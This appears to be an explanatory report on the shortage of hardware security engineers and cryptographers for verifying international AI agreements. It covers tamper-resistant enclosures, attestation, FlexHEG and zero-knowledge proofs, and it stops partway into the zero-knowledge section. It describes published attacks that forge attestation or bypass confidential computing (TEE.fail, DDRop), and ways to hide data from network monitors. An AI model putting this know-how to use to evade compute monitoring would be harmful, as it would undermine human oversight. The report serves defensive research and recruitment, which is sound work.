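# The shortage of hardware security engineers and applied cryptographers for AI verification

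## What AI verification is and which specialists it needs

AI verification means checking claims about how an organisation trains or runs AI models without having to trust that organisation. Most of the work centres on AI chips, the specialised processors that fill data centres. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and because they are physical objects, an inspector can count them and attach instruments to them, which is impossible with an algorithm. The claims can be quite narrow. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a British engineering firm that builds verification hardware, lists some examples: that certain chips only run existing models and do not train new ones, that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. In terms borrowed from computer security, the party that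 makes a claim and has to support it is the Prover, and the party that checks it is the Verifier.

### Why anyone would want to check

A state that restrains its own AI development is at a disadvantage if a rival secretly continues developing AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players fail to cooperate, though both would gain, because neither can rely on the other. They point to the late Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles made more arms-control deals politically realistic, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

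Diplomacy on AI has not reached that stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In a July statement, staff at AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

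The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable deal today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Better verification tools would allow narrower limits. Companies can use these tools too. An auditor may want to confirm that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests, and rival developers might agree not to train on dangerous virology data if each could check the others. Within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology, so the hardest technical problems arise mostly in agreements between countries.

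### Why a government is a harder opponent

*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes between checking a system you control and checking one that someone else operates. Checking someone else's system involves all the usual technical difficulties, and the operator may also be lying.

Ordinary security nearly always relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer, the factory or the cloud company. A government can order all of them to work together against the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, shows how trust removes the need for some checks. A Verifier that trusts a chip's designer doesn't need to check that the finished silicon matches the design files, and one that trusts the chip's own performance counters doesn't need power sensors. Against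 a state, the Verifier may need both checks, and the equipment is in a building that the Prover controls.

An attacker can also compromise the chips before they arrive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacker might insert a malicious block into the design, alter the chemical doping of the silicon, or swap one die for another inside the package, and a software patch can't repair any of these.

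The Prover also has good reason to distrust the Verifier. An inspector with free access to a data centre could copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which may have cost billions to produce. The equipment therefore has to detect what the Prover hides while revealing almost nothing else to the Verifier.

Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said that these scenarios differ from their usual threat models, meaning their assumptions about who attacks and by what means. This matters for recruitment because even an excellent chip-security engineer has probably spent a career assuming that their employer could be trusted.

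### The main technical routes

Baker and colleagues concluded from the literature and 18 expert interviews that a Verifier would have to establish both that the declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be sufficient on its own, so the others could still work if one failed.

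Whistleblowers, interviews and spies require no new hardware and could be available at short notice. Their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how well they keep quiet. They could also become less reliable as AI takes over research work and fewer humans know what a company is doing. Verification would then have to rely more on the technical layers.

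**Features inside the chip.** Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs code in a protected, encrypted part of the processor, and attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software a device is using. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a change to AI hardware, or to the software on it, that makes the hardware's use easier to verify. In principle, this approach leaves the smallest margin of error because the chip has direct access to the work. But the Verifier has to trust whoever designed the chip and manages its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically do not suit the largest models.

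**Network taps.** A tap copies data passing between chips or servers. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the chip. Cankaya and colleagues put theirs at the edge of the data centre, on every cable to the outside world. Their device computes hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that change if the data change, and sends only those to the Verifier. The Verifier can later pick any hash and demand that the Prover submit the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. The device also rewrites spare fields in the packet headers and evens out the packets' timing, because a Prover could hide messages in either. The device contains no processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters let the Prover see everything that goes to the Verifier, and a coin-flip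 protocol supplies random numbers that neither side can fix. The design blocks the Prover from smuggling out results but doesn't prevent the secret work itself, and it assumes physical monitoring that stops anyone from laying another cable.

**Power and other analog sensors.** A meter on a cluster's power supply gives a rough idea of how much computation the cluster performs, and perhaps of what kind. The Verifier can then check whether the declared work accounts for the total. Because the measurement is rough, it reveals few secrets, but it can also miss violations smaller than the margin of error. Narrowing that margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

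**Re-running a sample.** The Verifier can re-run a random sample of the Prover's computations instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the Prover's records is false and the Verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching one, however much traffic the data centre handles. However, AI computations do not always repeat exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, so an honest Prover might fail a strict comparison. The re-run also needs a small cluster that both sides trust.

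**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. It relies on mathematics for much of what would otherwise require trust in hardware. Generating the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

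Each route calls for its own mix of people:

| Route | Main work | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | Secure start-up, protected keys, attestation, checks that a chip matches its design | Hardware security engineers, firmware engineers, chip designers, formal verification researchers |
| Network taps | Copying and hashing traffic at full speed, closing hidden channels | FPGA, networking and photonics engineers, applied cryptographers |
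| Analog sensors | Measuring power, inferring the workload, protecting the sensor | Analog engineers, machine-learning systems engineers, tamper-resistance specialists |
| Re-running a sample | Making results repeatable, securing the checking cluster | Machine-learning systems engineers, security engineers |
| Cryptographic proofs | Making proofs fast enough for large models | Applied cryptographers, machine-learning systems engineers |

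An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, so it is useful for prototypes. Formal verification researchers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

### What was missing in early 2025, and what has changed

Baker and colleagues selected fourteen open problems and classified them as hardware, computer science and machine learning, or organisational. The hardware work includes well-vetted open-source designs for on-chip security, and suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures. The computer science work includes finding ways to tell from a cluster's internal traffic whether it ran only the declared work, and to spot code and data built to fool a partial re-run. The organisational work includes funding, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which specialists test a system by trying to break it. The computer science problems often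 also call for people who understand low-level implementation.

As of early 2025, most of these problems had received little or no work. That finding should be discounted somewhat, because the problems were chosen partly for having received little work relative to their difficulty. The explanation given for the neglect is still persuasive. Universities and industry do plenty of related research, but hardly anyone there has had reason to plan for a chipmaker, a cloud company and a government all colluding.

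Some items on the list have since gained designs and early prototypes. Cankaya and colleagues specified their tap in enough detail to build. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. At the May 2026 workshop, which drew over 100 researchers and engineers, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of unrepeatable results. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed initial measurements of the power signatures of AI chips. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing says it runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

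Progress inside the chip looks slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy from April, lists on-chip metering, proofs of training and hardware off-switches, the mechanisms most needed for treaties, as still in research and development. IFP found in August that no verification technology was mature and that most of the promising ones were not yet working prototypes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still called in late November for further research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. So "little or no work" no longer describes the field, but most of the problems remain open.

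The mix of skills in demand may also be shifting. Cankaya has since written that he underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would become viable, and that less invasive alternatives to network taps seem promising for capturing evidence. If he is right, some of the effort that would have gone into securing isolated auditing facilities could go into cryptography.

### Too few people, or too few drawn in?

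Discussion of a talent shortage tends to conflate two groups. The specialist pool is everyone with the needed skills in hardware security, secure firmware or applied cryptography, whatever they now work on. It includes people who harden payment cards against thieves and people who write proof systems for blockchains. The verification field is the much smaller group now working on technical AI verification. It has barely 50 people worldwide, by a measure IFP calls optimistic.

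The field of AI verification may be tiny because too few people have the skills it needs, or because too few of those who do have been drawn to it. If too few people have the skills, more specialists have to be trained. If enough people have them, the obstacle is that they have not heard of the work, have no job to move to, or earn more where they are.

Those who call for more specialists differ on what is slowing the work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton (2026) blames a first-mover problem and a bystander effect, in which many want the tools but few start building them. Milton runs Amodo, an interest he declares. He thinks Britain already has much of the chip-design and security skill required, which suggests a failure to recruit, but he also says that red-teaming calls for nation-state-level experience, which few people can have. Baker and colleagues likewise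 advise developers to finish initial prototypes and pilots before asking for world-class red teams, whose availability is limited. IFP identifies a different bottleneck, access to hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system over $3 million, so a new recruit may have nothing to test on.

The most specific appeal came from Naci Cankaya in 2026, after about 40 people met in Berkeley, California, to plan verification for future AI agreements. He described the field as tiny and held back by a lack of talent and money, and thought that one person with the right skills could make a difference. He asked for hardware security specialists, cryptographers, formal verification researchers, builders of hardware for high-frequency trading, and independent hackers who enjoy breaking things, as well as engineers who work with FPGAs, data-centre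 networks, silicon photonics, analog circuits or machine-learning systems. He also sought founders, diplomats, funders and programme managers. He did not require experience in AI verification, and invited fast learners with adjacent skills to get in touch.

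## Tamper-resistant hardware and secure firmware: what the work demands

A device that checks AI chips inside the Prover's data centre is useful only if nobody has opened or altered it and it runs the software that both sides agreed on. Tamper resistance is design that prevents, detects or responds to physical interference. Secure firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the device and lets it prove what it is running. The two depend on each other. For example, someone who breaks into the device and copies its signing key can forge the proof.

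One of the most detailed public designs for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper for ARIA, a British government research agency. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks what it does against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from interference. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely hard to find an inspector whom all the major powers trust, so the device would take the inspector's place.

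Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor directly in the path of data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip, an arrangement they call an Interlock. Engineers can then treat the chip as a black box, without having to trust its internal workings. The most promising place for outsiders to add an Interlock is the network interface controller, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already swap this part for another maker's, but current controllers carry up to 800 gigabits per second, and a replacement would have to match that speed.

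Firmware that counts the operations that go into a model is fiddly because it must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labelled 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own total, it records 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. So each Interlock has to keep a separate tally for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and send the whole list with any data it transmits. For a cluster of a million chips, the list comes to about 30 megabytes, which is manageable.

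### The enclosure

The designer first has to decide where to draw the tamper-resistant boundary, which can enclose a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a whole rack or, at the extreme, the entire data centre.

A boundary around the chip is very hard to break, because an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. But the chip then has to encrypt all data that leaves it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between chips would use about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%.

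A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around one model of chip, but an attacker who gets inside can reach dozens of chips at once. Hardware failures add to the risk, because a technician who opens the rack for a repair could also tamper with it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would have an interruption roughly every four weeks, although many of these wouldn't require anyone to open the rack. Ideally, nobody would ever open it, and the builder could include spare chips and leave failed ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where every chip connects to central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own chips, where a single dead chip disrupts the routing.

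The enclosure wall contains a mesh of fine conductors. A monitoring circuit continually measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or blade breaks a conductor. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches and rapid changes in temperature. The circuit needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable it by unplugging the machine. It also must not react when the server heats up under load, vibrates or ages, because a false alarm is expensive if the response destroys the hardware.

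When the circuit detects a breach, it erases the device's secret keys. The device can then no longer sign anything the Verifier would accept, and its regular "all OK" signal stops, which prompts the Verifier to investigate. But erasing the keys does not stop the owner from using the AI chip. If an agreement restricts future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before the attacker can remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest a capacitor that discharges into critical circuits, thousands of tiny antifuses that permanently alter the chip's wiring, or a small charge of nanothermite that burns the surface. Engineers could add capacitors to existing boards, but antifuses have to be designed into the chip from the start.

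The security boundary must also let heat out. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate must be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. If the boundary lies further out, the openings that let air or liquid through could also admit a probe. Air could flow through a metal foam that blocks any line of sight, with radio sensors checking that nobody has changed the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

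The work needs hardware security engineers, analog, mechanical and thermal engineers, and people who have run data centres and know what fails there. The hardware security engineers should have built sealed devices and seen competent people break them. General software engineers cannot learn this quickly. They are used to testing a change in minutes, but here each test uses up a physical sample, and a fault may come from glue, heat or a supplier's tolerances. Much of the knowledge is also not public, because makers of secure hardware tend to keep their protections secret.

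### Tamper evidence, unclonable keys and FIPS 140-3

Some of this difficulty is avoidable. An enclosure used to verify past behaviour need only be tamper-evident, meaning an inspector can later see if someone has opened it. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres usually have the cameras. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but opening and resealing a large share of a data centre's servers undetected would be much harder than defeating one seal in a laboratory.

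A physically unclonable function, or PUF, falls between tamper evidence and tamper response. It measures tiny manufacturing variations in a component and derives a secret key from them. In an enclosure, the component could be the mesh in the wall. Destroying the key then takes no battery or alarm, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties and the device can no longer derive the correct key to sign reports.

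Petrie and Aarne would combine PUFs with active sensors because PUFs have weaknesses. Deriving the key can take seconds, while an active sensor responds in closer to milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with the right laboratory equipment may be able to read it there. Losing the key doesn't stop the owner from running the AI chip unless the chip needs data that only the key can unlock. An attacker who obtained one copy of that data, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

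Buyers of secure hardware judge physical protection largely by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, nothing more |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any side, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced faults |

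In April 2025 only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had a Level 4 rating. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM product. They protect small cryptographic processors and aren't designed to release the heat of an AI server. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. A treaty would depend on that cost, because a state that wants to escape a limit on computing has to open thousands of devices, whereas a thief can steal a model by opening one.

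### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the enclosure is intact, and a Verifier abroad wants to know whether the server inside is running the agreed monitoring software. The Verifier can't rely on the software's own report, because altered software could report anything. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that the check has to start from something certain and build a chain of trust from it. That starting point is the root of trust, a small, dedicated part of the hardware that holds the secret keys on which all the other checks depend. Attestation then goes through six steps.

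**1. The root key.** At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own root secret and later certifies the public keys that go with it. Anyone who learns the secret can sign convincing reports that misstate what a machine is running, and none of the later steps will detect the deception. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates how to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software.

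**2. Secure boot.** When the server starts, the first code to run comes from memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection also blocks old versions, which may be correctly signed but have known vulnerabilities. On a chip without the right defences, an attacker can disturb the power supply at a precise moment to make a bad signature pass, then run their own firmware. Designers defend against this by repeating the important checks and comparing the results.

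**3. Measurement.** Secure boot blocks unauthorised firmware but keeps no record of what started. So each stage also computes a hash of the next one before handing over control, and adds it to a running value:

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ))

Here *c*ᵢ is the code of stage *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two values are joined. Changing one byte at any stage changes every later value. But if an attacker can overwrite the final value, the server can run a backdoored program while reporting a reputable program's fingerprint.

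**4. A fresh challenge.** The Verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, and the device has to include it in the report. Without this number, the Prover could record an accurate report, change the software and keep sending the old report.

**5. The signed report.** The device signs the measurement, the random number and its firmware version with a key derived from the root secret. The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the report, but not necessarily that the Verifier is talking to that chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how to tie a report to the connection that carries it. None of the seven methods his team tested prevented an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while diverting the client's data to a compromised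 machine. Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

**6. The comparison.** The Verifier checks the signature, the random number and the version, then compares the measurement with the value it expects. It must obtain that value independently, because a value supplied by the Prover would make the comparison meaningless. In practice, the Verifier has to compile the agreed source code itself and get a result that is identical byte for byte. A match shows only which program is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing technology, points out that the hardware protects the environment around a program and not the program itself. A bug in the agreed software therefore goes undetected at every step.

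Firmware engineers who have shipped secure boot on real chips do most of this work, together with applied cryptographers who design the keys and the protocol. Experience matters because some mistakes are permanent. Code in read-only memory can't be changed for the life of the chip, whereas a web developer can release a fix the same afternoon. Most programmers also reasonably assume that a processor carries out the instructions they wrote, but here an attacker may be able to make it skip one. Specialists get this wrong too. In the protocol in step 5, the trick worked even though the signature and the measurement were both sound.

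### Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Confidential computing, which relies on this kind of attestation, is the closest thing data centres already have to verification hardware. Four teams have shown that someone with brief physical access to the server can compromise it, using equipment that cost each team less than a good laptop.

| Attack | Published | What it defeated | Equipment cost |
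|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on older memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Attestation for Intel SGX, on older memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, on current memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on current memory | $159 in parts |

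Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV and SEV-SNP are designed to shield programs, or whole virtual machines, from the server's operator. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, and KU Leuven contrasted the price of their device with the millions the chipmakers had invested. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap using mostly second-hand equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Some of them later worked on TEE.fail, an attack that *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes as taking three minutes.

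*TEE.fail* bears most directly on AI. It ran work on Nvidia chips outside the protected environment and still passed the attestation that was supposed to show the work was inside. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged the measurement of step 3 on an Intel TDX machine. A virtual machine that the researchers had backdoored then obtained a valid signed report describing it as a trusted one. A treaty Verifier who relied on that report could not have known about the backdoor.

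The low prices can obscure the rare expertise needed to find such attacks. The $159 covers parts but not research or assembly, and the nine people behind DDRop came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. Repeating the attack takes much less expertise because the team has released its designs. A defender therefore has to employ someone with similar expertise to anticipate each new attack, while an attacker can wait for it to appear.

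Chipmakers cannot fix every flaw with an update. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the processors' memory encryption keeps data secret but does not guarantee that the data are current, a protection left out so that the encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to another feature of the encryption and concludes that correcting it means changing the hardware inside the processor. Chip designers would have to make that change, and it would help only future chips.

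Intel maintains that none of this breaks a promise, and in its official announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), it repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The guide to SEV-SNP takes the same view of AMD's system. It treats whoever hosts the machine as a possible attacker when they run software on it, but trusts them with the hardware. That is a sensible compromise for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, which has guards, a reputation to protect and little reason to physically tamper with its own machines.

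AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). Its Versal Premium Gen 2, presented at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, has memory encryption that blocks the replay of old data and defences against side channels, which leak information through signals such as power use, according to ServeTheHome. So the known gaps are within engineers' reach when a customer wants them closed. But Versal chips are reconfigurable processors, not the accelerators that train large models. For an older family of these reconfigurable chips, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* treats physical probing as out of scope and advises customers at higher risk to consider adding a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure.

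Testing that box is a separate discipline. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) divides physical attacks into side channels, fault injection (disturbing a chip with lasers, electromagnetic pulses or the like), and read-out with failure-analysis equipment such as ion beams. A red team for verification hardware would want people with laboratory experience in all three. An ordinary software penetration tester can look for flaws in code but has probably never recovered a key by measuring a chip's power use. To learn, they would need expensive equipment and a supply of chips they could destroy.

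### When the owner is the attacker

*TEE Anchor* recommends keeping servers in tightly guarded places such as cloud data centres, where outsiders can't reach them. Under a treaty this advice backfires, because the guards work for the Prover. They keep the Verifier's inspectors out while the Prover's engineers can spend as long as they like tampering with the servers.

The number of attackers changes too. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees because it would fear whistleblowers, though dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions-test cheating. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists. A state that has decided to break the treaty openly might assign thousands, who could spend months looking for a flaw and then exploit it on every chip in the country.

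Petrie and colleagues argue that for FlexHEG to work between rivals, the design has to be open source, and all the parties have to be able to monitor the supply chain of the enclosures and guarantee processors. A commercial vendor, by contrast, can ask customers to trust its account of what is inside the product, and makers of secure hardware usually rely on secrecy. Without that secrecy, FlexHEG's mesh and sensors have to keep out an attacker who has read the full plans and may have helped to draw them up. For example, a state taking part in the design could steer it towards an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular kind of laser.

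Publishing a chip's design does not show that the factory followed it. To check, the parties could pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare them with the published files. They could also run the checks on FPGAs, whose regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot, or buy one guarantee processor from each of three manufacturers and accept the majority answer when the processors disagree. Each option adds work that a commercial product avoids, and scanning needs chip analysts who can take a processor apart layer by layer and recognise a circuit that shouldn't be there. Software engineers get no comparable training, because the source code they review is normally what runs.

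Under a treaty, even control of device keys and firmware updates becomes a diplomatic question. Normally the manufacturer keeps the list of genuine device keys and signs all new firmware. Under a treaty, each party that monitors production could publish its own list for others to compare. The device could accept an update only if *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it, with a higher *k* for bigger changes. The code for this is short, but the decisions behind it are difficult. For instance, the parties might want a minimum set of permitted uses that no later update can withdraw. Nobody could then fix a security hole in that part of the firmware without the users' cooperation.

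A device that can destroy an AI chip when it detects tampering also poses a risk to the Prover, because a rival who could trigger it remotely could destroy the Prover's whole fleet. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no outside message can set it off. A rival might also use the device to slow the Prover's research by introducing occasional errors, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The red team has to look for this kind of sabotage too, so it tests the same device on behalf of two parties who distrust each other.

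Security measures can be imperfect and still meet Petrie and Aarne's standard, which is that cheating should leave most actors worse off in most circumstances. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would all help deter cheating. This standard seems achievable for tamper-evident hardware. Their more ambitious goal, an enclosure that can resist tampering by a state that no longer cares about being caught, is a research problem. They suggest that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better placed to judge whether anyone can solve it.

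### How long it takes, and how many people

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and partners began in 2019, is the best guide to how long open security hardware takes to develop. Its "Earl Grey" chip design went to manufacture in mid-2023, according to Electronic Design's *Open for Business*. The University of Cambridge says the first commercial-quality chip took five years of collaboration and investment by a coalition that included Google, Western Digital, Seagate and ETH Zurich. Fabrication of the production version started in early 2025, and in March 2026 Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. The project took seven years from launch to product, even though the chip was small, its backers were well funded, and no hostile government took part in the design.

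More than 275 people have contributed to OpenTitan, in over 29,200 recorded changes to the code, and the project runs more than 40,000 tests a night, according to daily.dev's *OpenTitan shipping in production*. Contributors come and go, so 275 isn't the size of the team, but if a tenth of them had worked on it full time throughout, the total would be about 190 person-years. Outside testing is still under way. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC joined the project in 2026 to test the chip against advanced physical and logical attacks, according to its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

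AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022. It is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into their own data-centre processors, so there is no separate chip to produce and sell. It is closer to what FlexHEG needs, and Petrie and Aarne list it with OpenTitan among the open designs that might be a basis for the guarantee processor.

They divide the development of FlexHEG into four projects and estimate the labour for each:

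| Project | Main skills | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Chip design, chip analysis | 12–44 |
| Verified log of what the chips computed | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 |
| Automatic checks on that log | Computer science, mathematics | 4 for basic checks, 10 or more for advanced ones |

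The figure for the guarantee processor combines 2–4 person-years to study existing components with 10–40 to design a new one. The four projects total between 42 and 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult, not counting the work of integrating them. Petrie and Aarne estimate the budget for a major outside effort at $10 million to $100 million.

The estimate of 10–40 person-years for the processor looks optimistic compared with OpenTitan. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenTitan's developers had to pioneer open-source methods and produce a complete chip, while a FlexHEG team could start from their work and design a block that goes into someone else's component. But the block would have to do things that OpenTitan doesn't, such as inspecting traffic at the speed of an AI cluster. The estimate for the enclosure covers only adapting existing tamper-evidence methods.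 An enclosure that responds to tampering and can withstand attacks by a state would be a separate project, which the estimates don't cover.

More staff would shorten only part of the schedule. If the parts fit existing servers easily, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers have to build them in, changing all the leading designs could take one to four years, and older chips could remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. In April 2025, they aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres then being planned. No verification technology is mature yet, so that date can no longer be met. Designs that avoid custom chips could be ready sooner.

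Some of the work doesn't need rare specialists. The automatic checks can begin as ordinary software on any computer, and able programmers and mathematicians could move into that work fairly easily. The same is true of parts of the computation log. The enclosure and the guarantee processor do depend on hardware security engineers and chip designers, and they account for 14 to 54 person-years, or about 5 to 18 people working full time for three years. That is a small number for the semiconductor industry but a large one for the verification field, which has barely 50 people.

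## Zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks: what the work demands

A zero-knowledge proof could replace much of the hardware described above. The Verifier checks a short file that the Prover could not realistically have produced unless its claim were true, so the Verifier doesn't have to rely on a sealed device to report what an AI chip did. The work needs cryptographers and programmers, and very few specialists in adhesives or cooling.

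Every such proof involves a public statement *x* and a witness *w*, the secret information that makes the statement true. For a chatbot's answer, *x* could be the question, the answer and a fingerprint of the model, while *w* is the weights and every intermediate value in the calculation. The proof system has to have these properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the Verifier accepts.
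- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no Prover with realistic computing power can make the Verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the Verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, someone who doesn't know *w* could simulate the Prover's messages so well that the Verifier couldn't tell them from real ones.

Practical systems also aim for succinctness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about trained language models, defines this as proof size and checking time that grow more slowly than the computation. A zk-SNARK is a succinct zero-knowledge proof that the Prover can send as a single message.

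### Turning a model into equations

The Prover first rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations over a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime *p*. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation, while field arithmetic is exact. To convert the floating-point numbers for use in the field, engineers multiply each one by a scale factor and round it to an integer, which is called quantisation.

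The choice of scale and field matters because a sum that is too large wraps around the field's prime. Suppose each entry in a matrix product is a sum of 4,096 smaller products. With signed 8-bit integers, the sum can't exceed about 67 million, which fits in Baby Bear, a popular field with a prime of about two billion. With 12-bit integers, the sum can reach 17 billion and wrap around, and a wrong result may then be indistinguishable from the right one. Designers can add checks on the size of the numbers or use a bigger field, but a multiplication in a 256-bit field takes an AI chip many ordinary integer operations.

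Next, the Prover commits to the weights by condensing them into a short fingerprint, often with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the Prover hashes blocks of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The Prover can later open the commitment at any position and show that the value there matches the root, but can no longer change the weights. The Prover has to commit to them only once because a finished model's weights stay the same from one question to the next.

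### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The usual method of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices computes 4,096² entries with 4,096 multiplications each, or 4,096³ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in total.

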